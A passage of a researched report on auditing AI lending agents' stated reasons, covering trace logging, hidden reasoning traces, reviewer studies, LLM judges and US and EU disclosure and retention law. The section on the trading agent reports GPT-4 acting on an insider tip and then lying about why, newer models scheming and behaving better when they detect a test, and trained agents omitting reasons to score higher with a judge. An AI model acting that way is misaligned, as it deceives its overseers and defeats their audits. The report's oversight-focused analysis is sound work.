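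*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) focuses on helping a person find the evidence. Ordinary software copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results into trace records. A language model groups these into steps and draws labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer of the Calder Joinery file could start at the refusal, follow a "supports" link to the coverage calculation, and open the page of the accounts behind it.

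Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions in which GPT-5.5 worked in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first, the agent summarised air-quality measurements. LEDGER's graph connected the agent's report to the tables and plot behind it, and showed that its first script had failed and needed repair. In the second, the agent added a function to a software library. It reported one passing test run in its closing message, but the graph showed two separate runs and which behaviour each had tested.

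These demonstrations did not measure how often the links were right or whether reviewers caught more mistakes. Kim and colleagues warn that the model can group records wrongly or draw a wrong link. A "supports" link is itself a language model's statement, so the auditor still has to open the underlying trace record.

### Why a supported reason may not be the real one

Suppose two agents assess Calder Joinery and both recommend refusal, agent A because the coverage is too low and agent B because of the ZIP code. Both open the accounts, calculate coverage of 1.10, and give the low coverage as their reason, with a pointer to page 3. Their records are identical except for the run number, and both receipts are valid.

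Only a counterfactual test can distinguish the two agents, because nothing in their records depends on what either would have done with a different file.

Records can sometimes rule a reason out, though. If the log shows that an agent wrote "decline" before it opened the bank statements, and the overdrafts appear nowhere else in its input, the overdrafts can't have led it to write that. At most, they kept it from changing its recommendation afterwards.

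### Which reasoning traces can a customer keep?

A bank that rents a model may also want to store the model's reasoning trace, but as of November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave customers the raw traces of the models they host.

According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, customers can get a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a different model. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty text field unless the customer asks for the summary. The full trace is returned only in encrypted form, which the customer can send back so that the model can continue its work. Several models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

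OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a similar arrangement. Customers can see how many reasoning tokens they paid for, but not the text. If OpenAI doesn't store the conversation, the customer receives an encrypted copy of the reasoning to use in later requests. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that, for safety, users see only a summary of the reasoning.

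Those summaries have sometimes been missing. A reply in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes this as a known behaviour of the older o3 model, particularly when the request includes tools. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that the "concise" setting had stopped returning anything. These posts are weak evidence about current models, but a bank should at least check that the field it stores contains text.

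AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while the later Claude 4 models return summaries. A bank can still get raw reasoning traces from some open-weight models, which are released for others to run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the traces from its own open-weight models.

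An auditor can't read the encrypted copy, and the summary is one model's account of another model's text. Anthropic says summaries preserve the key ideas, but a single mention of a ZIP code might not count as one. Losing it could be serious, because in Young's experiments the traces acknowledged planted hints far more often than the final answers did.

The bank can keep everything that passes through its own systems, including the prompt, the documents, the tool calls with their results, and the model's complete response. Storing only the text of the answer isn't enough, because an auditor couldn't tell whether Claude skipped its reasoning or Anthropic withheld it. If Claude skipped its reasoning, as it can on a simple request, the complete response contains no reasoning block. If Claude reasoned and Anthropic withheld the text, the response contains an empty block.

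### The costs of keeping more

For most loan decisions, the log takes up little space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 512 bytes per event, so 20 events for Calder Joinery would need about 10 kilobytes. A company with a million runs a day and a thousand events in each would add half a terabyte daily. These figures exclude the documents and most tool results, which an auditor needs to check a reason. The log only points to them. Checking is also fast. Writing, verifying and rechecking Hu and colleagues' receipts took about 2 milliseconds per run, while running the agent again took 17 seconds.

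Privacy is a more serious problem. Six months of bank statements may name the workshop's employees and customers, who never applied for a loan. Hu and colleagues warn that receipts can retain sensitive content and identifiers that someone could link to a person. They recommend restricting access, collecting no more than necessary and limiting how long the records are kept.

A company can store less by keeping a hash and a file size in place of the data. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for a common format, allows this. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that an original kept elsewhere is the same file, but can't use it to reconstruct a document that no longer exists. A hash also may not conceal the data. There are only 100,000 possible five-digit ZIP codes, so anyone can hash them all and look for a match, unless the company mixed a secret value into the calculation.

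Prompts and lending policies may be trade secrets, and a fraudster who knew the exact thresholds could tailor an application to them. The bank can let an auditor check this material without publishing it. In their test, Zhu and Chang encrypted the private evidence for an auditor. Without that evidence, the verifier could still confirm that all 30 runs were on record, but it couldn't confirm the economic claims about them.

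Privacy and retention rules may also require the bank to delete data, and deleting a record from a hash chain normally breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting sensitive content and building the chain from hashes of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, logs the erasure and leaves the hashes in place. With a log like this, an auditor could still confirm years later that the agent had recommended refusing Calder Joinery and that nobody had altered the entry. But the auditor could no longer check whether page 3 gave the firm's cash flow as $55,000.

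## Do reviewers notice when a justification misleads?

The loan officer at Calder Joinery's bank can compare the agent's reasons with the accounts, but can't tell from those reasons whether the ZIP code changed the recommendation. The officer could still be a useful safeguard if people tend to object to bad advice. To test this, researchers have to include some wrong advice on purpose, because a reviewer who agrees with everything looks competent as long as the advice is right.

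In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), participants judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They accepted the AI's answers more often when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes the same pattern in other studies of written explanations, where readers tended to believe plausible text without examining it closely.

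### Accepting a bad rule because it is clear

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published a large experiment on credit decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 UK adults five invented applications, each with an algorithm's decision. Participants imagined that they were the applicant, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers. Three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals:

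- the algorithm counted a debt collection that didn't appear in the applicant's profile;
- it refused someone who earned £180,000 because of debt collection alone;
- it ignored an applicant's income of £280,000.

One group saw a list of all the available data, with sources and the averages for past applicants, but nothing about how the algorithm used it. A second group saw the factors the algorithm used, with their importance, direction, sources and averages. A third group saw all of this plus the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people challenged each wrong decision and how many felt confident they could challenge one.

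| | Data only | Data and importance | Data, importance and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 76% | 76% |

A fourth group, which saw only the factors with their importance and direction, did about as well as the second.

These explanations faithfully described a flawed rule, but people who could read the rule objected to it less often. They understood part of the rule better: 83 to 85% of those who saw the importance of each factor could name the most important one, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense, though they call this speculative.

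The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because only the rule differs. The drop from 51% to 36% could also be due to a difference in the groups' lists. The first group's list covered every input, while the second group's covered only those the algorithm used, so the ignored income may have been less noticeable.

The participants were also consumers, not loan officers. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't establish whether people would do better with none. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of missed payments, but a cautious lender might defend that refusal by citing the risk of having to collect the debt.

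### Professionals who knew about the bias

People who make such decisions for a living might be harder to mislead. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group worked without AI, and the other two saw an AI's overall grade for each applicant and its grades for individual characteristics such as education and income.

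One version of the AI used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The other version used neither. The researchers told participants which version they had and warned those with the first that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Both AIs still changed who got chosen. Professionals who worked alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The discriminatory AI also made participants less likely to choose Italian applicants.

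EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. But these professionals knew about the bias, because the researchers had told them. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely. In later interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A loan officer with a lending target may be in a similar position.

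The experiment also had no group that saw the overall grades without the breakdown, so it can't establish whether the explanations made any difference.

### Reasons that point to the file

Reviewers may do better with reasons they can check against the documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant to help a Los Angeles court review claims by debt buyers. Most people these firms sue never respond, so the court has to check for itself whether the firm has proved its case. Case files average about 55 pages. For each legal requirement, such as evidence of who has owned the debt, the assistant recommends a verdict and highlights the supporting quotes or tables in the original file.

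In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest on requirements that involve a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%. The study compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so the citations may not account for all of the improvement.

A higher average also doesn't mean people catch the assistant's mistakes. Suppose students working alone judge 80% of requirements correctly and the assistant judges 95% correctly. Students who accept everything it recommends will score 95%, but they will repeat all of its mistakes, including those they would have avoided on their own.

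To measure whether reviewers notice misleading justifications, researchers have to look at wrong recommendations separately. They also have to compare the results with those of people who saw no advice, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own. *From Text to Trust* (2025) did this for predictions of income and reoffending, using analyses written by a language model. In one condition, participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often than people working alone happened to make the same mistakes. So written analysis doesn't always make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and its effect depends on how and when they see it.

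### What a model can check as a judge

A bank with thousands of files may use a second language model to check the justifications. *Loyal Agents* describes a judge of this kind. The agent it checks chooses between several options, gives one to four reasons, and cites numbered pieces of evidence for each. Some of the evidence is reliable, and some is material that the researchers wrote to mislead the agent. The check works like this:

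1. The judge receives the agent's reasons and both kinds of evidence, with labels that tell it which is which.
2. It considers each reason separately, using only the reliable evidence that the reason cites.
3. It gives 85 to 100 points for full support, 50 to 84 for a slight overstatement and 1 to 49 for partial support. A reason gets 0 if the evidence doesn't support it or contradicts it, or if the misleading material supplies its basis.
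4. Software averages the points.

Suppose Calder Joinery's agent gives three reasons. The first, coverage of 1.10, is on file and scores 100. The second, "three overdrafts in the last six months", scores 70 because one was seven months ago. The third, "poor management", scores 10 because its only evidence is the overdrafts. The average is 60, but the agent would have scored 100 if it had given only the first reason.

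The researchers trained small models with rewards for correct decisions and for high scores from a judge. The models got better at choosing evidence, but part of the improvement came from giving fewer reasons, and after training, 15 to 23% of their answers gave only one. If a bank trained an agent this way, the agent could learn to leave out reasons that an applicant needs to know.

The scores also don't reveal which agent makes better decisions:

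| Model | Correct decisions | Average score for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 59% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 71% | 99% |

The trained Llama model gives the best-supported reasons but still gets 29% of its decisions wrong. The judge checks only the reasons, so these errors aren't a fault in the judge. It seems reliable at that task, since its scores on 60 cases had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human annotators.

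The judge sees only the text and the citations, so its label for reasons based on misleading material can't establish what caused the decision, even though the wording suggests it does. If a fake endorsement persuaded the agent, and the agent then cited a genuine fact about the same product, the judge would count the reason as fully supported. It would do the same if an agent refused Calder Joinery because of its ZIP code but cited the low coverage. Arunkumar's judges did better when asked specifically about recourse, but a more specific question can't give a judge information about causes that is missing from the record.

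### The trading agent that gave another reason

An agent can also deliberately hide its reasons. In the best-known demonstration, *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for an invented company in financial trouble. A manager demanded better results, and another employee passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent knew that management disapproved of insider trading.

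In most runs, the agent bought the shares anyway. It then usually told its manager that it had acted on something other than the tip, such as market trends, and it often repeated this explanation when the manager asked directly. A judge that checks citations could have passed this report, since public market data may well have supported the purchase. An auditor with the full record would have been more likely to catch the deception, because the tip appeared in both the agent's input and its reasoning trace.

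The researchers designed the situation to put the agent under pressure, and it misbehaved less often when they reduced the pressure. GPT-4 is also long out of date, but *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) reported deception by several newer models that had a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it secretly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, which cut their rate from about 13% to below 1%. However, models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so part of that improvement may not carry over to real use.

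None of these rates estimates how often a loan agent lies. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, the stated reasons left out real influences, but the results can be explained without any intention to deceive.

### When the audited firm chooses the explanation

The bank has an interest in how Calder Joinery's file looks. It chooses the model and the explanation method, writes the prompt, and decides what to store. It can influence the justification without falsifying anything, for example by telling the agent not to mention locations. It can also rerun the agent whenever the reasons look awkward and keep only the last version.

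Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) made the general argument about methods like SHAP and LIME in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A rejected applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, while the lender wants to defend it. Since these methods often disagree and there is no accepted correct answer, the lender can pick whichever explanation suits it, and nobody can prove that it chose wrongly. With three methods and four defensible baselines, Calder Joinery's bank would have 12 explanations to choose from and would need only one that omits the ZIP code.

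Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods can't achieve the transparency the law is meant to secure, and that other mechanisms often serve the law's purposes better. An examiner with enough access to verify an explanation could examine the model directly instead.

Collecting many explanations may not help the auditor much. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who gathers decisions with their explanations and checks them for consistency. Each explanation applies only to applicants who closely resemble the one it was written for. When an application has many features, few applicants are that similar, so the auditor may need an impractical number of decisions and explanations.

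The argument is strongest when the lender chooses the method after seeing the results. A supervisor could remove most of that freedom by prescribing one method and one baseline in advance, although the prescribed method could still be unfaithful. The argument is also much weaker when the decision follows explicit rules.

A firm could go further and present a different model as the explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues called this *Fairwashing* (2019). Their software searched for simple sets of rules that mostly agreed with a complex model but looked fairer, and found suitable ones for data on income and on reoffending. An invented example shows how little disagreement this takes. A bank's model decides on 500 applicants from each of two groups, and a simple substitute agrees with it in 90% of cases:

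| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 20 points |
| Substitute | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | None |

The substitute refuses 50 people in group A whom the real model approved, and approves 50 in group B whom the real model refused. The bank could truthfully tell an auditor that these simple rules match 90% of its decisions. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, proposed looking for such substitutions by comparing the disagreements in each group. Here every disagreement favours group B, which would be suspicious. But the auditor needs the real model's decisions to make that comparison, and the bank controls those too.

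*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, is about how much access an auditor needs. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and activations, so the auditor can trace computations, search more efficiently for failures and retrain the model to test its capabilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the results of internal tests, to help them decide where to look. They argue that secure facilities and legal agreements can protect trade secrets.

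Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a test of a specific hypothesis, much like a legal proceeding. On that view, the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. Black-box access is enough to test whether Calder Joinery's ZIP code affects the recommendation, if the auditor can run the bank's actual agent as often as needed. An auditor who suspects that the bank is answering the test queries with a different model also needs evidence of what runs in daily use. A bank that rents a closed model can't grant white-box access.

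### Should a person approve every decision?

Some regulators doubt that having a person approve each recommendation helps much. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. At roundtables in late 2025, summarised by the Bank of England (2026), banks and insurers said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing systems and monitoring their outcomes.

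The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, emphasized human oversight instead. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), published on the same day as Alexander's article, reports that the EBA was meeting national authorities to make sure that people adequately oversee the work banks hand to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks. The two positions are compatible, since a bank can be accountable for its agent and still need people who understand what the agent is doing.

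Hurried human review is a weak safeguard even without AI. In the court that Worledge and colleagues studied, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. The researchers' assistants took 14 minutes per case. They reviewed 188 cases in which the court had already ruled for the debt buyer, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment.

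A bank may still prefer not to leave some decisions to an agent. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from its study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Whether Calder Joinery's pledged machine justifies an exception is one such case. But an officer who sees only the agent's argument for refusal may simply adopt it.

The officer could review the justification better with a way to test the agent. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, participants did best on the one error they could check directly, the debt collection missing from the applicant's profile, which more than 90% of each group challenged. If the officer could change a field in Calder Joinery's application and run the agent again, the officer could also check for an influence that the justification omits. None of the experiments described here gave reviewers such a tool, so nobody knows how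 well they would use it.

Large effects would be easy to find this way. In the invented test of Calder Joinery's file, raising the coverage from 1.10 to 1.30 increased approvals from 30% to 85%, and ten runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the increase. Changing the ZIP code increased approvals only from 30% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the bank would need about 160 runs of each version, which a central team with automated tests should handle.

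The bank would also have to decide what an officer should do after finding such an effect. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment already knew that their AI might lead them to discriminate, and in the interviews they asked for better guidance on when to override it.

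## What does the law require firms to explain and keep, and would these records satisfy it?

Calder Joinery's bank must by law tell the firm why it refused the loan and, separately, keep records of the application. Supervisors also check how banks control their models. The stored justification helps somewhat with all three, but it can look complete and still not meet the duty to explain, because the bank must state what actually led to the refusal.

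### Accurate main reasons for US applicants

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments. According to that history, applicants benefit from learning a specific reason, such as that they changed jobs too recently, but hearing only that they fell short of the lender's standards doesn't help them.

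Regulation B contains the detailed rules, which also cover business loans. When a business with annual revenue of $1 million or less completes an application, the lender must tell it the decision within 30 days and either give the reasons or explain how to request them. A larger business can get written reasons by asking for them in writing within 60 days of hearing the decision.

Under *Comment for 1002.9* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, as it stood in August 2026, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason that is true of the file but wasn't a factor in the decision doesn't meet this standard. If an agent calculates Calder Joinery's coverage correctly but recommends refusal because of the ZIP code, a notice that cites the coverage is inaccurate, even though page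 3 of the accounts supports the figure.

The lender has to disclose only the principal reasons, and it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice could just read "time in business". The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help. Regulation B therefore requires much less than a full account of a model's computation, which weakens Guo, Wu and Yiu's argument that current explanation methods can't satisfy financial regulation.

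A bank can use counterfactual tests to find out which factors were important enough to disclose. In the invented test of Calder Joinery's file, coverage was clearly a principal reason, while the ZIP code had a much smaller effect. The regulation doesn't set a percentage at which a factor becomes principal, so a lawyer could argue either way about the ZIP code. Disclosing the ZIP code also wouldn't make its use legal. If it was a proxy for ethnicity, the bank could face a discrimination claim even if its notice was honest.

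A refusal can also have several independent grounds. If a lender automatically refuses applicants because of a particular fact, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that fact. A notice that gives only one of several such grounds, like many of the explanations Arunkumar collected, can therefore fall short even if it is true. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to tell applicants how to get approved, but a lender that discloses every such ground will usually give them the information they need to work that out.

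The regulation treats a lender's internal policy, or a failure to reach the required score, as too general a reason on its own, so citing "clause 4.2" would not be enough. Lenders may use a checklist of common reasons, but Appendix C to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, states that ticking the closest item doesn't satisfy the duty if the lender used a different factor. Structured justifications carry the same risk when the software makes an agent choose from, say, 20 permitted reasons. If the real one isn't among them, the agent will produce a valid form with an inaccurate reason.

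The CFPB has also applied these rules to algorithms. In a text that Compliance Alliance reproduces, it requires lenders to disclose the actual factors even when a complex algorithm relies on data that would surprise the applicant, and rejects reasons that are too broad or vague. CFPB circulars from 2022 and 2023 took this position. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a bank should confirm a circular's status before citing it. The official interpretation also contains the duty to give accurate reasons, so that duty doesn't depend on the circulars.

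### Is an agent a scoring system or a person?

Regulation B distinguishes credit scoring systems from judgmental systems. In a scoring system, the disclosed reasons must come from the factors the system scored, and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average become the reasons.

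These two methods can produce different results, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Calder Joinery's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Overdrafts | 15 | 25 | 27 |
| Time in business | 10 | 18 | 15 |

The firm's largest shortfall is 15 points on coverage when it is compared with applicants at or just above the pass mark, and 12 points on overdrafts when it is compared with all applicants. The law allows either comparison, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. A bank therefore still has some freedom to choose a convenient baseline, which Bordt and colleagues criticised. The choice matters little in this example because all three factors fit in the notice, but with 20 factors it could determine whether an awkward one appears at all.

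Regulation B classifies any system for assessing applicants as judgmental unless the lender has derived it from data and shown that it is statistically sound. An agent that reads a file and recommends a refusal therefore seems to count as judgmental, although no person does the judging. The rule for judgmental systems fits such an agent poorly, because it ties the disclosed reasons to the factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed.

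If that person is the loan officer, and the officer read only the agent's table, the bank could argue that it has to disclose only the three reasons in the table, because the officer never considered the ZIP code, even if it changed the agent's recommendation. That argument looks weak, since the general rule concerns the factors the lender considered, and the bank used the agent to consider them. But the official interpretation doesn't mention language models, so a bank can't be sure how a court would apply it.

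Many banks combine scoring with judgement. The reasons must then come from the stage the applicant failed:

- If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons come from the scored factors.
- If the applicant passed the scoring stage but a judgmental review led to the refusal, the reasons come from that review.
- If the score fell in a grey band and a review followed, the reasons must come from both.

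Suppose a conventional model had put Calder Joinery in the grey band, and the agent and the officer had then reviewed the file. Even a perfectly faithful justification from the agent would give the bank only part of what it needs to write an accurate notice. The bank would also need a record of the score, the factors behind it and the stage at which the loan was refused. An ordinary log can reliably record that stage.

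### What a European applicant can ask for

EU law can require a different kind of explanation, but its data protection rules protect people, not companies. If a carpenter in Vienna applies for a loan in her own name and an automated system refuses it, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in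 the calculation is enough.

The court also suggested that a firm could meet the duty by telling the applicant how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual test provides that information. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for laypeople: "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

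An agent's list of reasons would probably be intelligible enough for the carpenter. But the judgment, like US law, depends on what the lender actually applied, and the list can't establish that. The list also can't show whether different data would have changed the decision unless the bank has run the tests. If the agent's decisions vary between runs, the bank might only be able to say honestly that a higher income would have made approval more likely, which is less clear than the single threshold a rule-based system can give.

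If an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the lender must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the lender's interests against the applicant's. The record must therefore be good enough for an authority to examine, even if the applicant never sees all of it.

This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, but a bank can't always avoid it by having a loan officer sign. The same court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case involved a separate credit agency, but an officer who approves whatever an AI agent recommends would raise a similar question. Logs showing which documents the officer opened and how often officers disagree with the agent would be better evidence of real human involvement than a signature.

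The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It applies if the decision relies on a high-risk AI system and significantly affects someone. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or screen job applicants are high-risk. The affected person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

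The bank could start from the agent's justification to explain the main elements of the decision, if it had tested that justification. It can't explain the system's role from the justification, because it has to know whether the officer saw the recommendation before forming a view and whether the officer changed anything. If the bank overwrote the agent's text with the officer's edits, it may no longer be able to explain that role.

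The carpenter probably can't use Article 86 against the bank before 2 December 2027. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to that date. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The GDPR right already applies.

### How long the records must last

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2019) requires creditors to keep records of credit applications. The table compares Regulation B's retention periods with those in some other rules.

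| Rule | What the firm must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, consumer credit | Application, information used to evaluate it, notice and reasons | 25 months |
| Regulation B, business with revenue up to $1 million | The same | 12 months |
| Regulation B, larger business | The same | 60 days, or 12 months if the applicant asks for reasons or asks the lender to keep the records |
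| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatically generated logs | Six months |
| US investment advisers | Records of orders and written communications about advice | Five years |
| US broker-dealers | Records of orders and business communications | Three years |

In Han's example, a federal examiner asked for an agent's reasons six months after it had rejected a loan. If the applicant was a larger business that had never asked for reasons, the bank could lawfully have deleted the file four months before the examiner asked. Regulation B extends the retention period if the bank knows of an investigation, but an examiner's routine question may come too late to extend it.

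Regulation B's retention rule covers recorded information that the lender used to evaluate the application. That clearly includes Calder Joinery's bank statements and probably includes the results that the agent's tools returned. Whether it includes the prompt, model version and settings is less clear, because they aren't information about the applicant. Without them an auditor can't rerun the case properly, so a bank might comply with the rule and still be unable to check whether its notice was accurate.

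A rented model may become unavailable while the bank still holds a complete file, especially over 25 months. If the bank waits for a complaint before it runs a counterfactual test, it may have to test a different model. It would be safer to run the tests while the original model is available and store the results with the file.

### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which a system might create a risk, and to monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

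Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the log for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit systems, so a bank has to work out for itself whether its log needs failed searches, retries and complete tool results. Monitoring an agent without these would be hard, but a bank that recorded only the names of the tools could still argue that it had a log.

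Article 12 does not require the log to explain why a model reached its decision. The decision record described earlier would satisfy the article better than the justification alone, and a log without any written reasons might well satisfy it too.

The words "under their control" also leave a gap in Article 19. A bank that builds a credit agent on a rented model is probably both the provider and the user of the high-risk system. The company that hosts the model has its own duties, but it isn't the provider of that system. If the company withholds the reasoning trace, the trace isn't under the bank's control, and Article 19 doesn't clearly require anyone to keep it.

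### When an agent gives investment advice or trades

US securities rules are more specific about transactions. An investment adviser must keep a memorandum of each order it places for a client, with the terms, the account, the date, the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. Broker-dealers, which trade for customers or on their own account, keep similar records. Rules that require a person's name are hard to apply to an AI agent. A firm could record the employee responsible for the agent, but it should also record that the agent made the choice. Otherwise, an examiner might question the employee about a judgement they never made.

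These rules mostly cover what happened rather than why. An agent could buy a share because of a confidential tip, as GPT-4 did in the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, and the order memorandum would still be complete and correct. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its best-interest rule for brokers in 2019, it encouraged firms to document the basis for some recommendations, such as complex ones, but did not require them to do so for every recommendation.

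Advisers must also keep written communications about the advice they give, so a firm has to keep any explanation of that advice that an agent sends to a client. The rules are less clear about a justification that stays in the firm's database, and less clear still about a reasoning trace that nobody reads. A firm that stores only what the client received could satisfy this part of the rules without keeping any evidence of how the agent produced the advice.

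The rules on electronic storage are more useful to an auditor. A broker-dealer can keep its required records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with an audit trail that shows who changed a record and when, and that allows the original to be recreated. Either method would prevent someone from replacing a record undetected. As with a hash chain, neither method establishes that the original was accurate.

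### How US supervisors treat models

Banks also have to show supervisors that they control their models. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced the main guidance on this, which dated from 2011. One of the three was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, and the OCC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Reserve issued the same guidance as SR 26-2.

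The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Suppose a bank uses a conventional model to score applicants, explicit rules to check eligibility, and a language model to write up the reasons. The guidance would cover only the scoring model. The applicant reads the language model's explanation, which can present a factor in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

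Banks are still expected to have controls on language models despite the exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a post by a software vendor, quotes the guidance as saying that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out the problem themselves. Even for the models it covers, the guidance has limited force, because the OCC states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

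The agencies also promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this joint request as planned, and it doesn't seem to have appeared by December 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three agencies, has published its own request, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

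US regulators were asking banks whether they could clearly track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for agents

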